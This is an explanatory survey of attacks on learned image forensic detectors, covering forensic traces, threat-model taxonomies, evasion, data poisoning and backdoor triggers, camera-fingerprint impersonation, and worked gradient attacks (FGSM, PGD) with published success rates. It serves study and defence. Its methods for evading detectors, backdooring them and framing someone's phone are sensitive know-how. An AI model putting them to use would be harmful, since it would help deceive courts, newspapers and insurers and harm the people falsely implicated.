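# Evasion, poisoning and impersonation attacks on learned image forensic detectors

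## What learned forensic detectors look for in an image

Image forensics is the study of where a digital image came from and what happened to it afterwards, using only the image itself. The field is older than AI-generated images, and researchers were already looking for cloned regions in photographs in 2003. Nowroozi (2020), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting*, states the field's premise that every processing step leaves subtle traces in an image. A forensic trace is a statistical regularity that a camera, an editing step, compression or an image generator leaves in the pixels. A forensic detector is a trained model that uses these traces to decide whether an image is real or fake (edited or AI-generated), or where it came from. Analysts used to design by hand the features that detectors measured. Most detectors now learn these features from examples,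 usually with neural networks, which has made detectors more accurate but also easier to attack.

### From the sensor to the social network

Suppose someone photographs an empty street with a phone and later pastes a parked car into the picture.

The earliest trace forms when light reaches the sensor. Manufacturing leaves each pixel with a tiny error proportional to the light it receives, so some pixels read slightly high and others slightly low in every photograph the camera takes. Analysts call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Because it differs even between two cameras of the same model, they treat it as the fingerprint of one device.

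A second regularity comes from how the phone records colour. A mosaic of filters covers the sensor, so each element records only red, green or blue light, and the phone fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, leaves a faint periodic correlation across the whole picture. The form of the correlation depends on the camera model, as Verdoliva explained in the survey *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020).

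The phone then saves the file, typically as a JPEG. JPEG cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The blocks leave a grid of slight discontinuities at their edges. The step sizes vary between programs, so they too can be clues to a file's origin.

When a car from another image is pasted into the street photo, resizing it to fit makes the software compute new pixels from old ones, which leaves a periodic pattern. The car also lacks the phone's PRNU, its demosaicing pattern may not match the street's, and its JPEG grid will often be out of line. Among other edits, contrast enhancement produces peaks and gaps in the histogram of brightness values, and median filtering, a common smoothing step, makes neighbouring pixels equal unusually often.

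Saving the edited picture rounds its values a second time. If the first save rounded a value to a multiple of 5 and the second rounds it to a multiple of 3, the possible results up to 30 are 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A single save to multiples of 3 could also produce 3, 12, 18 and 27. These gaps appear in the street but not in the car, which reveals the edit.

Once a picture is posted online, the platform may resize and recompress it. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank anything wider than 720 pixels to that width and saved it at JPEG qualities between 61 and 92, depending on the image. X shrank images to a width of 1,200 pixels and used quality 87, but left those of up to 768 by 768 pixels alone. Telegram limited the height to 800 pixels and used quality 85. A phone photograph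 of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would therefore come back from Facebook at 720 by 540, with about 3% of its original pixels.

### What a generator leaves instead

A generated image comes from a neural network rather than a camera sensor, and two families of generator matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into a picture in one pass. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Most current diffusion models do this in a compressed representation, called the latent space, and then use a decoder to expand the result into pixels. The decoder is one of two networks in an autoencoder; the other, the encoder, compresses images.

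Both families have to turn a small grid of numbers into a large one. This upsampling computes many pixels from few values, so neighbouring pixels are related in ways that a camera would not produce. The regularity appears as sharp peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which sorts its content from coarse patterns (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies).

Newer generators have weakened this trace without removing it. According to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), the losses an autoencoder causes still correlate with high-frequency content in SDXL and FLUX.1. The same paper found that when a model inpaints, or repaints part of a photograph, the background meant to stay unchanged also carries the trace. Across four inpainting pipelines, detection was easier when the background contained more of the trace, with a correlation of 0.99, though that is based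 on only four points.

### Training, thresholds and errors

To train a detector, developers collect images and label each as real or fake, or with the camera or generator it came from. They fit the model on a training set, tune its settings on a validation set, and measure its performance on a separate test set. Once deployed, the model no longer changes. It gives each image a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. Attackers can corrupt the training data (poisoning) or alter an image that the deployed detector will examine (evasion).

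The threshold affects how many fakes the detector misses and how many real photographs it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector that scores images from 0 to 1 is tested on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, 900 fakes and 50 real photographs might score above it. The true positive rate, the share of fakes caught, is then 90%, and the false alarm rate is 5%. At a threshold of 0.8, perhaps 700 fakes and 10 real photographs score above it, so the rates fall to 70% and 1%.

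If only one upload in a hundred is fake, 100,000 uploads contain 1,000 fakes and 99,000 real images. The lower threshold would catch 900 of the fakes and wrongly flag 4,950 real images (5%), so about five flags in six would be mistakes.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. However, an operator has to choose one threshold, and a detector with a good AUC may catch few fakes at a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

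A sensible way to choose the threshold is to use only real images, as *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) does, because an operator knows what real images look like but not which generator will appear next. However, the threshold holds only for images similar to those used to set it. When Pandey re-saved real photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, detectors set to a 5% false alarm rate flagged 15–19% of them.

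### Kinds of detector

Manipulation detectors look for signs of editing. Some return one verdict for the whole image. Others perform localisation, scoring every pixel to produce a map in which an edited region, such as a pasted car, should stand out. Many manipulation detectors first filter out the scene and analyse the remaining noise, because the scene makes traces of editing harder to detect.

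Camera identification aims to determine which device, or which model of device, took a photograph. To identify a single device, the analyst estimates its PRNU from a set of its photographs, extracts the noise from the image in question, and accepts a match if the two correlate strongly enough. Heavy processing in modern phones makes this harder because it leaves shared patterns in the images from every phone of a model. According to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), such patterns cause false matches for Samsung phones.

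Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones. At a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong pairings, the standard score recognised only 11.2% of true matches for the iPhone 17 Pro Max on one software version. Subtracting the average score that the same image obtained against other phones of that model raised this to 93.8%. So each phone's individual signal is still detectable beneath the signal that phones of the same model share. However, they had at most six phones per model and software version, and their method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates.

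Real-versus-synthetic classifiers decide whether a generator made the whole image. The well-known Neighboring Pixel Relationships (NPR) design detects traces of upsampling directly by passing the differences within 2-by-2 groups of pixels to a neural network. According to *EviDet* (2026), NPR relies on one form of the trace and performs worse once generators change how they upsample. A newer design adds a small classifier to a foundation model, a large network trained on a vast general collection of images. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained such a classifier on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. With the largest version of DINOv3 as the foundation model, it reached an average AUC of 0.988 over ten generators.

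Face forgery detectors specialise in swapped, re-animated or synthesised faces. Early fakes had eyes of two colours or badly formed teeth, and Verdoliva expected such visible flaws to vanish. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that later GANs no longer have one such flaw, the way earlier GANs aligned the eyes. A heuristic that relied on it had worked well enough to estimate that some 10,000 accounts with GAN-generated faces were active on X each day.

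Generator attribution identifies the generator that made a fake image, or the generator's family. It borrows its central idea from camera forensics, where averaging several images from the same source cancels out their content and leaves the source's fingerprint. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, separated unknown generators from known ones with an AUC of 0.89 given eight images from the source, but only 0.63 given one. They also tested how much of the fingerprint comes from the decoder. When they decoded the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder of version 2.1, their method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. For the newer SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, a pass through another family's autoencoder left the attribution unchanged in at least 19 of 24 sets, so other parts of those generators must contribute to the fingerprint.

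Reconstruction detectors pass an image through an autoencoder and measure how much it changes. An image that came out of the same autoencoder changes very little, whereas a photograph changes more. Pandey found that this trace is specific to the exact decoder. With the right decoder, the method caught 94–100% of images from four Stable Diffusion versions at a 5% false alarm rate, against 7–42% with a near-identical one. For SDXL, two releases of nominally the same autoencoder gave detection rates of 7% and 100%.

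### Why the traces are easy to disturb

Forensic traces are faint. PRNU, for example, is so weak that leftover scene detail easily swamps it in a single photograph. Many traces also sit in the differences between neighboring pixels, the fine detail that JPEG usually rounds most coarsely and downscaling averages away. Because the traces have nothing to do with what the picture shows, someone can wipe out a demosaicing pattern without changing anything a viewer would notice.

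Minor processing of an image can disrupt forensic detectors. Verdoliva shows that localisation methods relying on JPEG traces fail after one light re-compression at quality 90 or a resize to 90%. Pandey's trained detectors lost 19–27 points of true positive rate after one resize with a re-save, or after a mild blur.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six detectors on images uploaded to Facebook, X and Telegram, after training them on images that had not passed through these platforms. NPR caught every SDXL fake before upload, but only 21% after Facebook, 32% after Telegram and 62% after X. It still passed nearly all real photographs, so monitoring false alarms alone would not have revealed the drop. Small images, which X does not alter, served as a control, and NPR's detection rate on small Stable Diffusion 1.5 fakes stayed at 43%. For another detector, MISLNet, the false alarm rate on real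 face photographs rose from 1% to 59% after Facebook. The detectors that held up best had seen JPEG compression during training, which suggests that developers' choice of training data is part of the problem. According to *SDiFL* (2025), every localisation method tested also lost accuracy on images that had passed through social networks.

Compression can even add a misleading trace. JPEG AI, a standard from 2025, compresses images with neural networks, and its decoder upsamples much as an image generator does. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) ran nine synthetic-image detectors on real photographs before and after this compression. At the strongest setting, the false alarm rate rose for all nine and reached 96% or more for four. At a gentler setting most recovered, but one still flagged 97% of real photographs as synthetic.

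Detectors built on foundation models are the main exception to this fragility. Cozzolino and colleagues found that theirs were stable under resizing and under JPEG compression down to quality 55. To find out why, they regenerated real photographs with a diffusion model to obtain near-identical synthetic copies, then built hybrids with the low frequencies of one image and the high frequencies of the other. The detectors' scores depended mostly on the low frequencies, which everyday processing largely preserves. This stability helps with images in ordinary circulation, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. The cue is still statistical and unrelated to the subject of the picture, and replacing a narrow band of the lowest frequencies with real ones was enough to change the classification from fake to real.

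Compression by a platform damages forensic traces indiscriminately, whereas an attacker can target them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong while a person sees no difference. The attacker works out which way to change each pixel to push the model's score towards the wrong answer. Each change has little effect alone, but the network combines evidence from hundreds of thousands of pixels, so small pushes in a consistent direction add up. All kinds of image classifiers have this weakness. Nowroozi argues that forensic detectors are more vulnerable because the traces they depend on are already weak and deep learning adds its own fragility. The developer of an animal classifier can at least hope to make it rely on shapes that people can see, but a forensic detector can't rely on visible content because a good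 fake shows nothing that a real photograph could not.

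## How to classify an attack by timing, goal and the attacker's knowledge

Attackers who tamper with a test image or a detector's training data may want to cause different errors. Making a fake pass as real and making a photograph seem to come from an innocent person's phone take different preparation and hurt different people. Researchers classify these attacks in several ways, and their categories overlap and sometimes share names. When judging a robustness claim, it helps to write down the threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can change) before considering the category names.

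### Four questions to ask about an attack

An assessor can get most of the way with four questions, in this order:

1. What does the attacker change: the training data, the test image, or both?
2. Which wrong answer does the attacker want: any error, a verdict of "real", or one named source?
3. What does the attacker know: the model, the training data, only the task, or nothing?
4. Who suffers from the error?

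The first question is what the attacker can change, because the answer can rule out a class of attack. An attacker without access to the training data cannot poison it, however much they know about the detector.

Attacks also differ in how much they may change the image. Many researchers cap the change with a perturbation budget so that a viewer would not notice it. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) questions whether a real adversary faces any such limit. It describes its low-distortion attacks as harder than those people might use in practice, and defends them as a worst case worth studying.

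Some field evidence supports this view. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Phishing pages are not photographs, but a forger who can re-save a picture can use the same methods.

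An attacker can choose among wrong answers only if the detector has more than two possible outputs. A real-versus-fake classifier has two, so any error on a fake labels it "real". A tool that assigns an image to one of 30 camera models has 29 possible wrong answers, and an attacker may want a particular one.

The verdict also depends on the operator's threshold. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) includes the threshold in its threat model by defining a margin, m = logit(p) − logit(τ), where p is the detector's probability that the image is fake, τ is the threshold, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The detector flags an image whose margin is positive, and the attacker tries to push the margin below zero. At a threshold of 0.5, a fake that scores 0.7 has a margin of about 0.85, so the attacker must lower its score to evade detection.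 At a threshold of 0.8, its margin is about −0.54 and it passes unaltered. Counting it as a successful attack would overstate the attack success rate.

Papers usually describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box, but both terms are broad. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* uses "black-box" for an attacker who has neither the target detector's internals nor its predictions. Vassilev and colleagues also use it for an attacker who can send images to the detector and see its answers. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries. Score-based attacks use the detector's numerical score, while decision-based attacks use only its verdict.

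*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) considers both kinds of querying often infeasible in practice and white-box access largely unrealistic. It therefore concentrates on transfer, where the attacker works on a surrogate detector and submits the result to the real one once. However, the operator determines whether queries are feasible. An attacker can easily get a thousand answers from a public website that scores any upload, but may get none from a detector inside a platform's moderation system.

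The NIST taxonomy itself uses "white-box" in two senses. In its general definitions, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, and an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not that data is gray-box, an intermediate category. In its section on evasion, a white-box attacker only needs to know the architecture and parameters. The looser sense is the useful one for evasion, because the attacker works out the pixel changes from the model itself.

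The terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't fit some detectors well. For example, some reconstruction detectors have no trained classifier, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that the usual definitions do not suit them. Such a detector works best when its set of autoencoders includes the one that made the fake. But the attacker knows that autoencoder and has access to it, and so has white-box access in the same cases where the detector works best. If the set lacks that autoencoder, the fake may pass without any perturbation.

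In attribution, the attacker may know a lot about the image's generator and little about the detector. *SPRINT* (2025), which proposes using a secret key to attribute images to generators, therefore treats access to the generator and access to the detector separately. Its attacker knows how the scheme works and can request images from the candidate generators, but never queries the deployed detector. An attacker who optimises against the keyed detector must have obtained the key, and *SPRINT* counts that as a compromised secret instead of ordinary white-box access.

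It is easy to forget to ask whom an attack harms. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) mentions inadmissible evidence and wrongful conviction among the possible consequences of adversarial images, and creating an alibi among the motives for editing an image. A false alibi harms the people who rely on the verdict, while a photograph wrongly tied to a suspect's phone harms the suspect. An operator who counts only missed fakes will overlook the second kind of harm.

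*Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-generated images, gives a short threat model that lets readers tell whether the results apply to their own situation. The adversary wants a generated image to pass as real while keeping its visual quality and content. The adversary may run the image through a reconstruction or re-generation step, or add perturbations built on surrogate detectors. The paper limits its robustness claims to those attacks and common degradations, and excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised against the detector itself. The claims do not cover poisoning either, because it is not among the listed attacks.

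### Three published schemes

Nowroozi and colleagues classify attacks by influence, specificity and security violation. Influence concerns timing, with causative attackers adding malicious samples to the training data and explorative attackers leaving the trained model unchanged and manipulating the test data. Specificity concerns breadth, with targeted attacks aimed at one algorithm or group of samples and indiscriminate attacks at a whole class of algorithms. Security violation concerns the kind of error. An integrity attack makes malicious samples pass as normal, which raises the number of missed fakes. An availability attack causes errors of any type until the detector is unusable.

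They treat knowledge separately. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the whole forensic algorithm and can search for the smallest change that reverses its decision. With limited knowledge there are three options:

- In an attack on a surrogate detector, the attacker guesses the missing parameters or gathers similar training data, builds a stand-in, and attacks that.
- In a universal attack, the attacker knows which features the analyst uses but not the exact statistic, and tries to defeat every detector that uses those features.
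- In a laundering attack, the attacker knows very little and applies basic processing, such as filtering or resampling, that erases traces in general.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Some early laundering methods targeted one particular trace, such as resampling, as a perfect-knowledge attack might, but Nowroozi and colleagues explain that their inventors used the forensic algorithm mostly to prove that the method worked and hardly at all to guide it. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) uses a simpler division, between attacks on a specific trace or method and generic attacks that try to erase all traces of forgery.

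In *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023) first classify attacks by goal. They define counter-forensics as anything that hinders or misleads a forensic analysis. Most of it is evasion, which conceals the traces of manipulation so that a fake passes as genuine. They name two attacks with other goals, implanting traces to mislead the analyst and poisoning the training data to insert a backdoor. They then sort evasion by the attacker's knowledge, from laundering through universal attacks to attacks on one particular detector. They also point out that an analyst may notice the damage from laundering and decline to draw any conclusion. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to keep a picture out of evidence, so preventing a conclusion is another possible goal.

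The NIST taxonomy, whose latest final edition dates from March 2025, covers machine learning in general. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Privacy compromise has no counterpart in the forensic schemes, but it includes model extraction, in which the attacker steals information about a model. The attacker could use that information to build a surrogate for a later evasion attack.

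The NIST taxonomy defines attacker capabilities more specifically than the forensic literature does. An attacker may control training data, test data, the model's parameters or the source code, and may have query access. "Label limit" refers to whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the poisoned samples, which is not possible in a clean-label attack. Each attack class has an identifier that a tester can cite to avoid ambiguity, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning.

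NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, so it may matter less to forensics than the 2025 edition. It still classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

The terms "targeted" and "universal" have different meanings in these schemes. Nowroozi and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims at a specific algorithm or group of samples. Lorch and colleagues use the term for an attack that conceals the traces one detector searches for. Vassilev and colleagues call evasion targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, and poisoning targeted when the attacker chooses the few samples on which the model should fail. A universal attack in forensics works against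 many detectors, whereas a universal perturbation in the NIST taxonomy works on many images.

"Forgery" also has several meanings. In much forensic writing, it means a manipulated image. In *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), a forgery attack makes a real image look AI-generated, and in *SPRINT*, it gets an image attributed to a wrong source chosen by the attacker.

### Timing and goal are separate axes

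Evasion and poisoning are defined by when the attacker acts, and impersonation by what the attacker wants. Listing the three together is common and convenient, but an attack can belong to two of the categories.

Impersonation usually happens at test time, since the attacker has an image and wants it to carry somebody else's trace, but it can also happen through the reference data. Identifying a phone by its PRNU depends on a reference set of its photographs. Someone who slipped in photographs from a different phone would corrupt the estimated pattern, and images from that other phone could then match it without being altered.

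Backdoor attacks take place at both training and test time. The attacker first poisons the training set so that the detector learns a hidden rule, then activates the rule by adding a trigger to a test image. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Both steps are necessary because the trigger has no effect on a detector trained without the poisoned data, and a poisoned detector behaves normally on images without the trigger.

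An attack can also happen long before it causes harm. Poisoning happens during training, but the errors appear after deployment, perhaps on images the attacker has never seen.

A good robustness result for one combination of timing and goal doesn't carry over to another. A detector that resists evasion at test time may still have learned from poisoned data. A high true positive rate on attacked fakes doesn't measure how many real photographs the same attacker could get flagged as fake. A detector without a trained classifier has no training labels to flip, but if its operator sets the threshold from sample images, an attacker who can add images to that sample may be able to shift the threshold.

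### Is impersonation a class of its own?

One can reasonably call impersonation a kind of targeted evasion, which needs no separate class if the methods are the same. The attacker changes a test image until a trained model gives the answer they chose, and this is how Vassilev and colleagues define evasion. Their index has no entry for impersonation. They describe a well-known attack on face recognition in which the attacker wears printed eyeglass frames, either to avoid recognition or to pass as another person. The two versions differ only in the objective used in the optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues also count as evasion the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020, some of which involved images or videos of other people. Nowroozi and colleagues likewise list copying a camera's fingerprint as an attack on a surrogate, rather than as its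 own class, because the attacker must estimate the fingerprint from available images.

The argument for putting impersonation in a separate class is that its methods often differ from those of evasion. Lorch and colleagues list implanting traces among attacks with goals other than evasion. This is reasonable because implanting supplies false evidence rather than concealing real evidence. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* describes an earlier method that manipulated images using a real camera's firmware. The resulting images have that camera's statistics, and camera identification methods readily attribute them to it. The detector correctly detects a trace that is present, so training it to ignore small adversarial changes would not help.

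Knowing about a detector helps an attacker evade it, but imitating a camera or generator requires examples of its output. *SPRINT* therefore separates access to the detector from access to those examples. Impersonation causes a false match or a false alarm instead of a miss, and the victim is often someone who had nothing to do with the image.

The two positions mostly concern different attacks. Suppose a forger adjusts pixels until one neural network attributes the image to camera B. If the image has no trace resembling B's sensor pattern or demosaicing, the attack is targeted evasion. If the forger has copied B's sensor pattern into the image, it is impersonation. A second detector built on a different principle can help distinguish the two, because perturbations that exploit one network's weaknesses may not affect the second detector, while a good copy of the sensor pattern should mislead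 any method that relies on that pattern.

Real attacks can mix evasion and impersonation, and even Lorch and colleagues mention GANs that falsify camera model traces while discussing evasion. For forensic work, it still seems better to treat impersonation as its own category, because an operator who files it under evasion will probably test only for missed fakes. The assessor should then record the attack's timing separately.

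### Five cases

Suppose that the forger slightly alters the pixels of the street photograph with the pasted car from the previous section until a manipulation detector classifies it as real. The forger changes only the test image and wants the answer "real". The forger may know anything from the entire model to nothing about it, and the assessor has to find out how much, because it affects how hard the attack is. The attack harms whoever acts on the verdict, such as a newspaper or an insurer. The schemes classify this attack consistently but use different names. Lorch and colleagues and the NIST taxonomy call it evasion, and Nowroozi and colleagues call it an explorative integrity attack. If an AI system had generated the whole image, *AI-generated Image Detection* would call the alteration a removal attack.

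Suppose a developer pays outside workers to label training images, and one of them marks some fakes as real. This is poisoning by flipped labels. The worker changes no pixels and never sees a test image. If the worker flips labels only from fake to real, the detector tends to learn to let fakes through, which is an integrity violation. If the worker flips labels in both directions, the aim is more likely to make the detector generally unreliable, which is an availability attack. The worker needs to know the task and have access to the training data, but doesn't need to know what kind of model the developer will train. In the NIST taxonomy this is data poisoning with control over the labels, and Nowroozi and colleagues class it as causative. The attack harms the operator and everyone who relies on the detector, since it may now pass fakes made by people with no connection to the worker.

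In a backdoor attack, a worker who labels training images could add a faint pattern, called a trigger, to some of the fakes and label them real. The detector learns to associate the pattern with real photographs, so it passes a new fake when the attacker later adds the same pattern. The attacker changes both the training data and the test image, and wants the answer "real" only when the trigger is present. They need to know the pattern, the task and how to get samples into the training set. The developer can miss the backdoor because tests on ordinary images look fine.

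Two variants of the backdoor attack need less access. In a clean-label version the attacker cannot choose labels, so they might put the pattern on real photographs, which are already correctly labelled "real". If the developer outsources training, a malicious contractor could plant the backdoor through the source code. A backdoor is causative on the influence axis of Nowroozi and colleagues. This is correct but leaves out the second stage, where an operator who recognised the pattern could still block the image.

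The fourth case is an image given another camera's trace. Someone takes an incriminating picture with their own phone, estimates a colleague's PRNU pattern from photographs the colleague posted online, and transfers that pattern into the picture. This is impersonation, because the attacker changes the test image to have it attributed to one specific source. They need enough images from the colleague's phone and a general idea of how camera identification works, but not necessarily the analyst's software. The colleague is a victim, and the court may be one too. Lorch and colleagues would call this implanting traces, Nowroozi and colleagues would call it a surrogate attack, and in the NIST taxonomy it is evasion with a target class.

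The fifth case reverses the first. Someone embarrassed by a real photograph alters it so that a detector classifies it as AI-generated, then circulates the altered copy. *AI-generated Image Detection* defines the attack as successful if D(x + δ) = 1, where D is a detector that returns 1 for AI-generated images and 0 otherwise, x is a real image and δ is the change. The attacker changes only the test image, and the knowledge needed varies as in the first case. The victims are the photographer, whose genuine work loses credibility, and the public.

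The hardest case to classify is an attack that makes a detector flag a real image as fake. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an integrity violation, because the model's output serves the adversary's goal. In the scheme of Nowroozi and colleagues, integrity attacks only raise the number of missed fakes, and a single false alarm isn't an availability attack either, so the case has no natural place. If the attacker adds a generator's characteristic trace, the attack is impersonation. If they only push one detector's score past its threshold, it is closer to targeted evasion, although nothing has escaped detection.

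Intent complicates classification further, because an analyst often can't tell from the image alone whether anyone meant to cause a detector's error. *AI-generated Image Detection* distinguishes adversarial perturbations from common ones, such as standard image processing, and notes that ordinary users apply common ones for harmless reasons. For example, the false alarms that followed JPEG AI compression involved no attacker.

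### The three classes compared

The table gives the usual form of each class. The fifth case is listed under impersonation because the attacker is assumed to supply a generator's trace.

| Attack class | Timing | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Intended error | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Test time | The test image | Anything from the full model (white-box) to almost nothing (laundering) | A fake passes as real | People who rely on the verdict |
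| Poisoning | Training time; a backdoor also needs test time | Some training images, their labels, or both; for a backdoor, also the test image | The task and a route into the training data; knowledge of the model may help | Errors of any kind, or "real" for chosen images or images with the trigger | The operator and everyone who relies on the detector |
| Impersonation | Usually test time | The test image, and usually sample images from the source | The source's trace; knowledge of the detector may help | A chosen wrong source, or a real photograph judged synthetic | The owner of the imitated camera, the company behind the imitated generator, or the maker of the discredited photograph |

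## Evasion when the attacker has the detector

An attacker with white-box access to a detector can calculate how its score responds to each pixel and use that to alter a fake until it passes. Even where such access is unrealistic, studying these attacks shows how much of a detector's robustness depends on secrecy.

### The problem and how a gradient solves it

Let f(x) be the detector's score for an image x, where a higher score means "more likely fake", and let τ be the operator's threshold. The attacker starts with a fake x that scores above τ and looks for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

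minimise f(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures how far x′ is from x, and ε is the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if f(x′) falls below τ.

Published attacks mostly measure distance in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers usually write its limit as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight steps on the 0–255 scale that most images use for brightness. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed. None of them measures exactly what a person would notice, but if the distance is small enough, the change is invisible.

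The attacker can also look for the smallest d(x, x′) that brings f(x′) below τ. Carlini and Farid used both forms of the problem in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. The first form shows how often an attack of a given size works, and the second shows how large a change each image needs.

The attacker solves either form with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel value rises. Developers already compute gradients backwards from a neural network's output to its weights during training, and continuing the same calculation back to the input gives the gradient for the pixels. The attacker then lowers every pixel value with a positive rate and raises every one with a negative rate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves each pixel value by the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller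 steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it.

A detector that reads only two pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its score is

f(x) = 0.6·x₁ − 0.4·x₂ − 23.2

and it calls an image fake if the score is above 0. A fake with pixel values (100, 90) scores 60 − 36 − 23.2 = 0.8, so the detector catches it. The gradient is (0.6, −0.4). With a budget of one grey level, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which gives (99, 91) and a score of 59.4 − 36.4 − 23.2 = −0.2. The detector now calls the image real. The other three ways of moving both pixels by one level give scores of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8, so the direction of the change matters as much as its size.

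In a full image the direction matters far more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a linear detector might give each of them a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by one level moves the score by only 0.01, but changing all of them by one level, in directions chosen so that the effects add up, moves it by about 1,505. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 4. Both kinds of noise are equally strong and invisible to a viewer. An attacker who chooses the directions could bring a score of 0.8 to zero by changing each value by only about 0.0005 of a level.

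Real detectors are nonlinear, but most neural networks are almost linear over a small enough change to the input, and PGD corrects for the remaining nonlinearity by recalculating the gradient at each step.

### What the first attacks achieved

In 2018 it was unclear how badly evasion would affect forensics. For *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018) cut 200 photographs from each of nine devices into patches of 128 by 128 pixels. They trained four detectors to tell untouched patches from patches that they had blurred, compressed as JPEGs, median-filtered or resized, with an easy and a difficult version of each edit. Three were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. Bayar2016 was a small network, Cozzolino2017 reproduced hand-designed features called SPAM in network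 form, and Xception had 42 layers. The fourth used the SPAM features directly in a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier. SPAM features count how often particular patterns occur among neighbouring pixels after a filter has removed the scene content.

Each CNN was attacked with FGSM at a budget of one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Before the attack, Bayar2016 caught at least 90% of the patches for every type of edit. Afterwards it caught none for seven of the eight edits and 0.02% for the eighth. Xception had caught at least 88% for every edit, and fell to below 1% for six edits and to 7.5% and 18% for the other two. Cozzolino2017 still caught 88% of patches edited with a strong (7 by 7) median filter, but only 0% to 32% for the other seven edits.

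When Gragnaniello and colleagues built the perturbation against Bayar2016, the strongly median-filtered patches fooled that network completely, but the SPAM detector and Cozzolino2017 still caught more than 99% of them. The perturbation had pushed the patches across one network's decision boundary without restoring the statistics of an untouched photograph. Restoring those statistics is harder but works against more detectors. When the researchers trained a GAN to undo the traces of median filtering, each of the four detectors caught fewer than half of the restored patches.

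Two years later, Carlini and Farid attacked detectors of synthetic images. Their main target used a standard image-recognition architecture, ResNet-50, and its developers had trained it on 720,000 images, half of them from a single generator, ProGAN. It also recognised images from ten generators that were not in its training data. Its AUC on 94,036 images was 0.97 and stayed above 0.94 after blurring or JPEG compression, which made it robust by the standards of the time.

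They attacked 10,000 fakes from that set. At a 5% false alarm rate, a total ℓ2 change of 0.02 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) cut the true positive rate to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. An attacker needs a change more than 16 times as large to bring an ordinary object classifier with the same architecture down to chance. This supports Nowroozi's argument that forensic detectors are more fragile than other image classifiers.

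They also limited the attack to changing selected pixels by one whole grey level. Altering 1% of the pixels made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. Altering 4% raised this to about 90%, and altering 11% raised it to nearly all of them. A second detector, which uses an image's frequency spectrum and also identifies the generator, detected 99% of ProGAN images before the attack and none after they altered half the pixels. For this detector, they counted an attack as successful only if the image was classified as real, not if it was attributed to the wrong generator.

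The reverse attack, making a real photograph look fake, was harder. Fooling the first detector on half of the real images required changing just under 7% of the pixels.

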